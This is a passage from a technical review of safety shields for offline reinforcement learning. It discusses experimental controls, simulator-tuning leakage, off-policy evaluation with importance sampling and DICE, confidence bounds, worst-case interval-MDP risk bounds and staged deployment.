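The effect of the threshold is also easiest to study with an exact model. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) generated the models for their shields automatically from the code of small grid worlds. In one, an agent had to cross slippery ground next to lava. They trained agents with a threshold of 0.01, with a threshold of 0.001, and without a shield, five times each. Both shielded agents earned high rewards early and had few accidents. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

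That last finding should hold offline too, since it concerns what an agent can learn about safety from its reward, not how the agent gets its data. But the experiment didn't test any agent after removing its shield. The shielded and unshielded agents also used different implementations of the learning algorithm, PPO. Running the shielded implementation with every action allowed would have ruled out that difference as a cause.

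### Giving the unshielded agent the same knowledge

An unshielded learner can use the list of unsafe states by subtracting a penalty from its reward whenever it enters one. For a fair comparison with an offline shield, the learner should also get the transition graph and the intervals. It could then look for the policy with the best worst-case penalized return on the same interval MDP. The shield and the penalty would differ only in how they use the information.

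The size of the penalty needs care. Suppose an action earns an extra reward of g and has an immediate failure risk of p. With a penalty of c, the agent gains from taking the action if

g − p · c > 0, or p < g / c

When g is 1, the penalty has to be 5 to imitate a threshold of θ = 0.2 and 100 to imitate θ = 0.01. Because g varies from state to state, no single penalty reproduces a shield. Researchers should therefore try a range of penalties and compare the methods' returns at equal failure rates.

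Comparing failure rates alone would favour agents that do very little. Tabbara and Sibai also ran FISOR on their two speed-limit tasks. Its normalised costs were 0.01 and 0.03, among the lowest in the experiment, but its normalised rewards were only −0.08 and 0.08. BC-Safe with Tabbara and Sibai's filter had similar costs, but its rewards were 0.45 and 0.56.

BC-Safe, which imitates only the recorded runs that were safe, is a useful control because it uses safety labels without a shield, a model or a reward. It works best when the agent's actions determine whether a run is safe, and it can fail badly when the outcome depends mostly on chance. Suppose half of all recorded runs include a gamble with a 10 per cent risk of failure, and nothing else is dangerous. Removing the failed runs, which are 5 per cent of the total, reduces the share that include the gamble only from 50 to 47 per cent.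 A policy that imitates the remaining runs therefore gambles almost as often as before. A shield that estimates the risk of the action could block the gamble.

### Taking the shield apart

Random blocking tests whether having fewer actions to choose from is enough to explain a gain. In each state, the control blocks as many actions as the shield does but picks them at random. If the shield is a run-time filter, the control makes corrections in random directions, matching the filter's corrections in size and in the fraction of time steps at which they occur.

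Blocking actions at random is a weak control because it often removes the only route to the goal. A stronger control blocks the actions with the fewest records in the dataset, since a simple count might work about as well as a worst-case shield. Castañeda and colleagues used a control of this kind, a filter that allowed only actions to which their imitation model assigned a high probability.

Galesloot and colleagues included a shielded baseline without learning, which separates the effect of removing bad actions from the effect of optimising the policy afterwards.

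To find out what the data contribute, researchers can replace the shield with other versions that use the same threshold:

| Version of the shield | What it adds to the comparison |
|---|---|
| Graph only, with every interval from nearly 0 to 1 | The value of knowing which transitions are possible |
| Observed frequencies, without intervals | The value of the recorded outcomes |
| Worst case over the intervals | The value of caution about sampling error |
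| Exact probabilities | The total effect of having to estimate the model |

Comparing a worst-case shield with a best-case shield built from the same data would also test the effect of caution. In an example from Brorholt and colleagues, an action's estimated risk is between 10 and 30 per cent, and the limit is 20 per cent. The worst-case shield assumes a risk of 30 per cent and blocks the action, while the best-case shield assumes 10 per cent and allows it.

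The shield with exact probabilities will not necessarily outperform one with estimated probabilities, since wide intervals can compensate for a threshold that is too loose. Such a result shouldn't count as an advantage of estimation. In a simulated problem, all of these versions are easy to compute because the researchers know the true model.

### Varying the data and the threshold together

Galesloot and colleagues used one threshold for each problem, so their curves combine the effect of more data with the effect of a looser shield. Testing each dataset size with several thresholds would separate the two effects.

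The size of a dataset is also a poor measure of how well it covers dangerous states. Galesloot and colleagues could vary this coverage in their experiments by changing the behaviour policies, which mix a sensible policy with random choice. In *Random MDPs*, the mixture is half optimal policy and half random. A mixture with less random choice would leave fewer records near the traps, but they used only one mixture for each problem.

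The shield's advantage over SPIBB would probably be greatest at intermediate coverage. For example, if a move fails one time in three and has three records or fewer, SPIBB with N∧ = 3 keeps the old policy's probability for it. With four records, SPIBB relies on the data, and there is a (2/3)⁴, or about 20 per cent, chance that all four ended safely. Even then, the worst-case shield would treat the move as dangerous. With 100 records, both methods would have ample evidence of the risk.

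Every arm should use the same datasets. If two arms have results with the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ across D shared datasets, the variance of their average difference is

2σ²(1 − ρ) / D

With separate datasets it is 2σ²/D. For ρ = 0.8, sharing the datasets gives the same precision with a fifth as many.

Galesloot and colleagues ran all their methods on the same dataset in each repetition, but they report the averages for each method separately. The differences between the shielded and unshielded policies on each dataset would show how often the shield made the policy worse. The 1%-CVaR can't show this, since the ten worst datasets for the shielded algorithm may not be the ten worst for the unshielded one.

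### Tuning in the simulator

In several of the studies above, researchers ran many versions of a policy in the simulator and reported the best one. This violates the offline premise because they used the simulator to choose the policy.

The effect on safety results can be large. Suppose a method's normalised cost varies with its settings and is roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A user who picks one setting without testing it has a 34 per cent chance of getting a policy within the limit of 1. Researchers who test ten settings in the simulator have a 98.5 per cent chance of finding at least one such policy. The policy they report is safe, but a user with only the method would usually have ended up with an unsafe one.

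This kind of leakage is common enough that researchers have studied it directly. According to *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Kurenkov and Kolesnikov showed how each algorithm's performance depends on the number of unreported simulator runs its designers use. They concluded that plain behaviour cloning outperformed every other method they compared.

Researchers can choose settings from the data alone by using off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's performance from data that another policy collected. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that these estimators have their own settings, which people usually tune with online runs. The choice can therefore easily end up depending on the simulator.

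*From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of how long buses should wait at stops, shows one way to check a selection method. It trained policies with many settings on one historical dataset and compared the value each policy's own network predicted with the return the policy achieved. The settings that failed outright also had low predicted values, so a user could have ruled them out without running the policies. A shield needs a similar check for safety, because a high predicted return is weak evidence that a policy avoids rare failures.

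A shielded algorithm also has extra settings, such as the threshold θ and the tolerance κ, so it has more chances to improve through tuning than an unshielded one. Each arm should get the same number of simulator runs for tuning, or none. The threshold shouldn't be tuned for return, because it is meant to represent how much risk the user accepts.

### When pessimism looks like safety

An unshielded offline agent can also be safe for reasons unrelated to its reward or to any safety method. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that on many benchmark datasets, offline algorithms learned safe and successful policies from deliberately wrong rewards, including rewards that were zero everywhere and true rewards with the sign reversed.

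The paper attributes this to the pessimism of offline algorithms combined with the biased way people usually collect data. The algorithms are pessimistic about actions and states missing from the data, so the agent has an incentive to stay where it has data for as long as possible. If a driving dataset contains only careful drivers, for example, an agent that stays close to the data will keep out of the ditch, even if the reward is zero everywhere and so doesn't penalize driving into it.

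Experiments can misjudge a shield's effect in two ways. If the unshielded agent is already very safe, the shield has little left to prevent, and the experiment underestimates what the shield could do on other data. A worst-case shield also keeps the agent away from unfamiliar actions, so an improvement attributed to the shield may come from pessimism alone.

Training the unshielded agent with zero or reversed rewards would also help. If the agent is still safe, its safety comes from the dataset and the algorithm's pessimism. Another useful test is to add the shield to an algorithm without pessimism, such as one that picks the best policy on the estimated model. Galesloot and colleagues tested their shield only with SPIBB and DUIPI, which both already avoid relying on scarce data. Datasets with many records of dangerous behaviour also make a harder test, because staying close to such data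 doesn't keep an agent safe.

The table shows which controls appear in the main results of three offline studies. Behaviour cloning with a filter counts as a shielded baseline, because the cloned policy imitates the policy that collected the data without optimising any reward.

| Control | Galesloot and colleagues | Tabbara and Sibai | Tayal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms of the two-by-two design | A and C (same as D) | A and B | A and B |
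| Same safety knowledge without a shield | Partly: penalties in the reward, but no graph | Mostly: policies trained on the same costs | Partly: constrained policies, probably without the known safety margin |
| Imitation of safe runs only | No | Yes | No |
| Random blocking | No | No | No |
| Shielded baseline without learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shield from the true model | No | No | Partly: true dynamics, but a learned barrier |
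| Zero or reversed rewards | No | No | No |
| What the researchers varied | Dataset size | Filter settings and network size | Filter settings and accuracy of the dynamics model |

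## Can a shielded policy be evaluated before it is ever run?

The offline experiments described so far train on fixed data, but their scores come from a simulator or the true transition probabilities. A hospital with only patient records can't score a policy that way. Off-policy evaluation can estimate a policy's return from recorded data, but it works badly for violations that are rare or missing in the data. In small problems with known states, a worst-case calculation on the interval MDP can do better.

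### Reweighting recorded runs

Importance sampling is a widely used method of off-policy evaluation. It gives more weight to the recorded runs that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. If π is the new policy and π_b the behaviour policy, the weight of run i is

w_i = Π over steps t of π(a_t | s_t) / π_b(a_t | s_t)

and the estimated return of the new policy is

Ĵ(π) = (1/n) · Σ w_i R_i

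where R_i is the total reward of run i. Putting the run's total cost in place of R_i gives an estimate of the expected cost. Putting 1 for a run with a violation and 0 for any other run gives an estimate of the violation rate. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel out, so the method needs no model of the environment.

The method applies unchanged to a shielded policy. In the earlier example with 20 visits to a state, shielded SPIBB chose "down" with probability 0.8 and "left" with probability 0.2, while the baseline chose them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1. Each of the four records of "down" therefore has a weight of 4 at this step, and each of the two records of "left" has a weight of 2. The other 14 records have a weight of zero because the shielded policy never takes those actions.

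The weights multiply over the steps of a run. Suppose the shielded policy always picks the same action in a given state, and the behaviour policy takes that action half the time at each of 10 steps. On average, only one recorded run in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 matches the shielded policy at all 10 steps, and it has a weight of 1,024. All other runs have a weight of zero. A dataset of 1,000 runs has a 38 per cent chance of containing no matching run.

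A per-decision variant, described in the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), reduces the problem by weighting each reward only by the choices made up to that point. A cost at step 3 then has a weight of 8 instead of 1,024. Levine and colleagues describe dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which introduces some bias but can greatly reduce the variance. If the behaviour policy is unknown, the user can estimate it from the data. *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (2018) even reports smaller errors with an estimated behaviour policy than with the true one.

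None of this helps if the new policy takes actions that the behaviour policy never took, as the shielded baseline of Galesloot and colleagues can. If 30 per cent of the new policy's runs would include such an action, those runs are missing from the estimate, and the average weight will be about 0.7 instead of 1. An average weight well below 1 is therefore a warning sign, though it can also occur by chance in a small dataset.

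A safety filter for continuous actions moves any action it corrects exactly onto the boundary of the safe actions. If the behaviour policy sampled its actions from a continuous range, it had zero probability of choosing an action exactly on that boundary. Importance sampling therefore can't evaluate the corrected steps, which matter most for judging the filter.

### A dataset without violations

If no recorded run contains a violation, every term in the sum used to estimate the violation rate is zero, so the estimate is zero whatever the true rate. This is likely when the behaviour policy rarely caused violations, and certain if someone removed the unsafe runs from the data.

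The estimate can also be zero when the data do contain violations. Suppose the shielded policy in the ten-step example has a true violation rate of 10 per cent. On average, only one recorded run in 10,240 both matches the policy and ends in a violation. In 91 per cent of datasets of 1,000 runs, there is no such run and the estimate is zero. If there is exactly one, the estimate is 102 per cent. Although the estimates are correct on average across datasets, no single estimate is useful.

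The missing information has to come from outside the dataset. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) studies learning from datasets without unsafe examples and gives the learner a natural-language description of the safety constraint. A shield's list of unsafe states and graph of possible transitions also provide information about safety that the dataset lacks.

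### Confidence bounds and held-out data

Before deployment, users need a bound that is probably correct, not just an estimate. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) proposes a way to compute a lower bound on a policy's expected return without running it. For cost or violations, users need an upper bound instead.

*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives the simplest version, which uses Hoeffding's inequality. If the weighted results lie within a range of width b, the margin is b times as wide as for an observed frequency:

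b · √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

In the ten-step example, the weighted result of a run is between 0 and 1,024. With 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05, the margin is 44, although a violation rate can't exceed 1. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 770 million runs.

Thomas and colleagues used an inequality designed for weighted returns, but *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) reports that even this needs too much data for settings such as robotics. Researchers therefore often use approximate bounds, such as those from bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the recorded runs with replacement and measures how much the estimate varies. This is dangerous when violations are rare. If no run with nonzero weight contains a violation, the estimate is zero in every new sample, and so is the upper bound.

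The zero-violation formula can give a valid bound for this case. If none of the n recorded runs both matches the policy and contains a violation, the true share of runs that do both is at most about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. Multiplying by 1,024 gives an upper bound of about 3,072/n on the policy's violation rate. Getting this bound below 1 per cent takes about 307,000 recorded runs, compared with about 300 episodes without a violation if the policy itself is run.

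These bounds assume that the user chose the policy without looking at the test data. With two actions at each of ten steps, there are 1,024 possible action sequences, so 1,000 recorded runs contain about one match for each. Even if every sequence led to a violation half the time, about 630 of them would have an estimated violation rate of zero. A learning algorithm that searched the same data for a safe policy would pick one of these.

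The user therefore has to set aside some runs for the test and build both the policy and the shield from the rest, because the shield also depends on the data. Holding back half of a small dataset makes the shield's intervals about 40 per cent wider, so the shield will usually be more cautious.

Repeated testing weakens the guarantee too. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh) proposed an algorithm that returns a policy below a chosen performance level with probability at most δ, and a version that repeats this to improve the policy several times. It originally bounded the probability of an error over k rounds at 2δ. Thomas (2017) corrected this to kδ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. With δ = 0.05, the upper bound for ten rounds is therefore 50 per cent instead of 10.

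### An early test of the whole procedure

*Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning* (Radi, Hanna and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a user can judge from such bounds when a new policy is ready. The task was *Mountain Car*, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The data came from a partly trained policy that acted at random 30 per cent of the time and provided 300 new runs in each of up to ten rounds. Of each 300, the researchers used 20 for training and kept 280 for the test, because tight bounds need more data than training does.

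The researchers combined three learning algorithms with three bootstrap methods for computing a 95 per cent lower bound on the return. A policy passed when its lower bound exceeded the return of the policy that supplied the data. To check the bounds, they ran each policy for 1,000 episodes in the simulator and averaged all results over 40 repetitions.

Two of the learning algorithms produced policies that were better than the old one. Importance sampling with normalised weights never showed this improvement. A learned model of the environment did, as did a doubly robust estimator, which uses importance weights to correct errors in a model's prediction. For the learning algorithm Double DQN, both of these methods showed the improvement by the fourth round, after 1,200 recorded runs.

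The experiment is encouraging for return but doesn't settle the question for shields, because it had no shield or safety cost and covered only one small task. Radi and colleagues used new runs in each round to avoid the problems of reusing test data. But each round still has a chance of error, so the chance of wrongly approving a policy at least once in ten rounds is higher than 5 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that the bounds are also approximate.

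### Estimating cost from visits to states

Another family of methods, called DICE ("stationary distribution correction estimation"), avoids multiplying weights over a whole run. It gives each recorded state and action a single weight:

w(s, a) = d_π(s, a) / d_D(s, a)

Here d_π is how often the new policy would visit the state and take the action, with later visits counting for less, and d_D is how often that pair appears in the dataset. The average of w(s, a) · c(s, a) over the dataset, where c is the cost, estimates the new policy's expected cost per step.

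Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found a serious flaw in recent versions of this method. These versions leave out part of the gradient to make training more stable, and they produce better policies, but the weights they learn are only π(a | s) / π_b(a | s). This ratio corrects for the choice of action in each state but ignores how often the new policy reaches that state. On the frozen lake, if the old policy went down the left-hand side and the new one goes along the top row, the estimate would still mostly count the risks of the left-hand side. A constrained learner that relied on these weights failed to keep its cost within the limit.

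Kim and colleagues solve a second optimisation problem to recover the missing state weights. They tested the result on three robot locomotion tasks by comparing the estimated returns with the returns that the policies achieved:

| Error in estimated return (root mean square) | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action weights only | 90.6 | 87.6 | 111.6 |
| With recovered state weights | 20.7 | 26.4 | 9.2 |
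| DualDICE, an older method | 58.1 | 162.8 | 20.5 |
| IHOPE, which also recovers state weights | 78.6 | 57.9 | 90.0 |

These errors are in estimates of return, and an estimator that is accurate for return may still be poor for rare costs. The evidence on cost is indirect. CORSDICE, the learning algorithm that uses the corrected estimates, stayed within the cost limit on all 38 DSRL tasks at the benchmark's original limits, often by a small margin. Good cost estimates could explain this result, but so could choosing settings in the simulator.

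DICE shares the main weakness of importance sampling. If every recorded cost is zero, the estimated cost is zero for any weights.

### Testing the filter or the training data

Some recent work certifies something other than the policy. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, evaluate filters for robots that plan from camera images. They label each logged action by whether a backup policy could still keep the robot safe afterwards. The filter gives every action a danger score, and a held-out set of n dangerous actions determines the threshold, which is the k-th smallest of their scores with

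k = δ(n + 1), rounded down

With 199 held-out dangerous actions and δ = 0.05, the threshold is their tenth-lowest score, and the filter refuses every action that scores at or above it. The probability that a new dangerous action gets through is then at most 5 per cent, provided it comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones.

The guarantee covers only a single step. With δ = 0.05, if a policy proposed a dangerous action at each of ten steps, the chance that at least one got through could be as high as 50 per cent. A new policy may also propose different dangerous actions from those in the log. The method needs at least 19 dangerous examples for δ = 0.05 and 99 for δ = 0.01, so it can't use a log that contains only safe behaviour.

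Mootz and colleagues also use the log alone to measure how cautious a filter has to be. They group similar situations and actions into cells and calculate the overlap, which is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a dangerous one. A filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse at least this share of the safe actions to refuse all the dangerous ones. A user can therefore learn something about unnecessary interventions before running the filter. However, labeling an action as safe or dangerous requires data from following the backup policy after that action, which ordinary records rarely include.

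Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, certify the training data. Their method ranks recorded runs by estimated safety and uses 200 yes-or-no labels to choose a cutoff. A policy then imitates the selected runs. With 90 per cent confidence, at most 25 per cent of the selected runs exceed the cost limit. If no cutoff passes the test, the method issues no certificate, which happened on 11 of 15 DSRL tasks.

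A policy that imitates mostly or entirely safe runs can still be unsafe. On Swimmer, 14.5 per cent of the selected runs exceeded the cost limit of 20, yet the policy that imitated them had an average cost of about 59. Even policies that imitated only safe runs exceeded the limit on three of 20 tasks. Haroon and Fleming had to run the policies to get a bound on the policies' own violation rate.

### The worst case for a finished policy

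For a small problem, as mentioned earlier, the shield's interval MDP can also give a worst-case failure probability for the finished policy. To evaluate a policy π, we replace the maximum over actions in the shield's calculation with the policy's actual choices:

V_π(s) = Σ over a of π(a | s) · [ min over T of Σ T(s′ | s, a) · V_π(s′) ]

As before, V_π is 1 in target states and 0 in unsafe states. If a shield corrects the policy at run time, π(a | s) has to be the probability of taking action a in state s after the correction.

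The bound follows from an argument that is not in the paper. We start with a value of 1 in target states and 0 elsewhere, and apply the equation k times. If we used the true transition probabilities instead of the minimum, the result would be the exact probability that the policy reaches a target within k steps without entering an unsafe state. When all the intervals contain the true probabilities, the minimum can't be larger than the true sum, so the worst-case value never exceeds the true one for any k. The policy's true probability of failure from the start state s₀ is therefore at most 1 − V_π(s₀).

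This bound covers the risk of the whole run, and it counts a run that never reaches a target as a failure.

For the intervals of Galesloot and colleagues, with the small repair described earlier, the chance that all of them contain the true probabilities is at least 1 − δ. Whether the intervals are correct has nothing to do with which policy we evaluate. If they are correct, the bound holds for every policy at once:

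P( for every π, true failure probability of π ≤ 1 − V_π(s₀) ) ≥ 1 − δ

An importance sampling bound holds with probability 1 − δ for one policy that the user chose without using the test data. The worst-case bound also holds for a policy that an algorithm chose after searching the whole dataset, so the user can build the shield, train the policy and evaluate it on the same records.

The bound also lets a user choose the shield's threshold θ without a simulator. The user can train policies with ten thresholds, compute the bound for each, and keep the policy with the best estimated return among those whose worst-case risk is acceptable. The user does not need to correct for the number of thresholds tried. The same intervals give a lower bound on return and an upper bound on expected cost, and all these bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.

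The worst-case calculation can also make better use of the data. Suppose 2,000 recorded runs all pass through the same ten states, whatever actions the behaviour policy takes. In each state, the behaviour policy takes the new policy's action half the time, so there are about 1,000 records of that action per state. Each action leads either to the next state or to a fall, and no run contains a fall. The table compares upper bounds on the new policy's failure rate at 90 per cent confidence. The bound for the interval MDP uses the same error allowance as the earlier 800-transition problem.

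| Method | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Above 100%, so no information |
| Interval MDP, Hoeffding intervals | 51% |
| Interval MDP, Clopper–Pearson intervals | 9% |
| Running the new policy for 2,000 clean episodes | 0.1% |

Importance sampling uses only the runs that match the new policy at all ten steps, of which there are about two, whereas the interval MDP uses every record of an action the new policy would take, even if the rest of that run was different.

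The bound is informative only if the intervals are narrow along the whole route. With only a few records per action, as in most of *Pac-Man*, it will often be close to 100 per cent. The policy may still be safe, but there is too little data to show it.

The calculation also depends on the shield's assumptions, including the list of states and the graph, so if they omit a hazard, both the shield and its evaluation will be too optimistic. Importance sampling doesn't need the list or the graph. For robots with continuous states, researchers can fit a model and use bootstrapping, as *Bootstrapping with Models* does, but the resulting bounds are approximate.

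### Starting deployment in stages

If the bounds from recorded data are too loose, the remaining evidence has to come from the real system. A cautious first step is to run the shield without letting it act. The old policy stays in control, and the system logs every action the shield would have blocked and what happened next.

These records can show that some actions the shield would block are usually harmless. This evidence can't be collected once the shield is active, because it prevents those actions. The new records also provide test data that was not used for the shield or the policy. However, they come from the states that the old policy visits, so they can't show how the new policy will behave in the states it reaches by itself. The framework of Radi and colleagues has the same limitation, because the old controller supplies the data until the new policy passes its test.

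When the shield starts to act, the log should include the action the policy proposed, the action the system carried out, and the probability of each. Later users need the proposed action to calculate the intervention rate. If the log omits the probabilities, users have to estimate them before applying importance sampling. Importance sampling can't evaluate a looser shield even from a complete log, because the log contains none of the actions that the looser shield would newly allow.

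The new policy can then take control under supervision, with a person or a backup controller ready to step in. Each finished episode counts as direct evidence, without weighting. Haroon and Fleming counted episodes this way in a simulator, giving each a yes-or-no label. Their Clopper–Pearson calculation put the chance of exceeding the cost limit at 22 per cent for their method and 63 per cent for imitation of the whole dataset. These figures pool episodes from 15 tasks, so they don't bound the risk in any single task.

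Even at this stage, very rare failures take many tests to measure. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs fewer tests because it concentrates them on the parts of a process that most affect the worst outcomes. Evaluators must be able to test those parts separately, which they can't do with a fixed log and often can't do with a patient or a car in traffic.

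Supervision also makes violations harder to count, because nobody knows how an episode would have ended if the supervisor hadn't stepped in. Counting every such episode as a violation may overstate the policy's risk, but it keeps the upper bound valid. Leaving these episodes out could make the policy look safer than it is, because they are the ones most likely to have ended badly.
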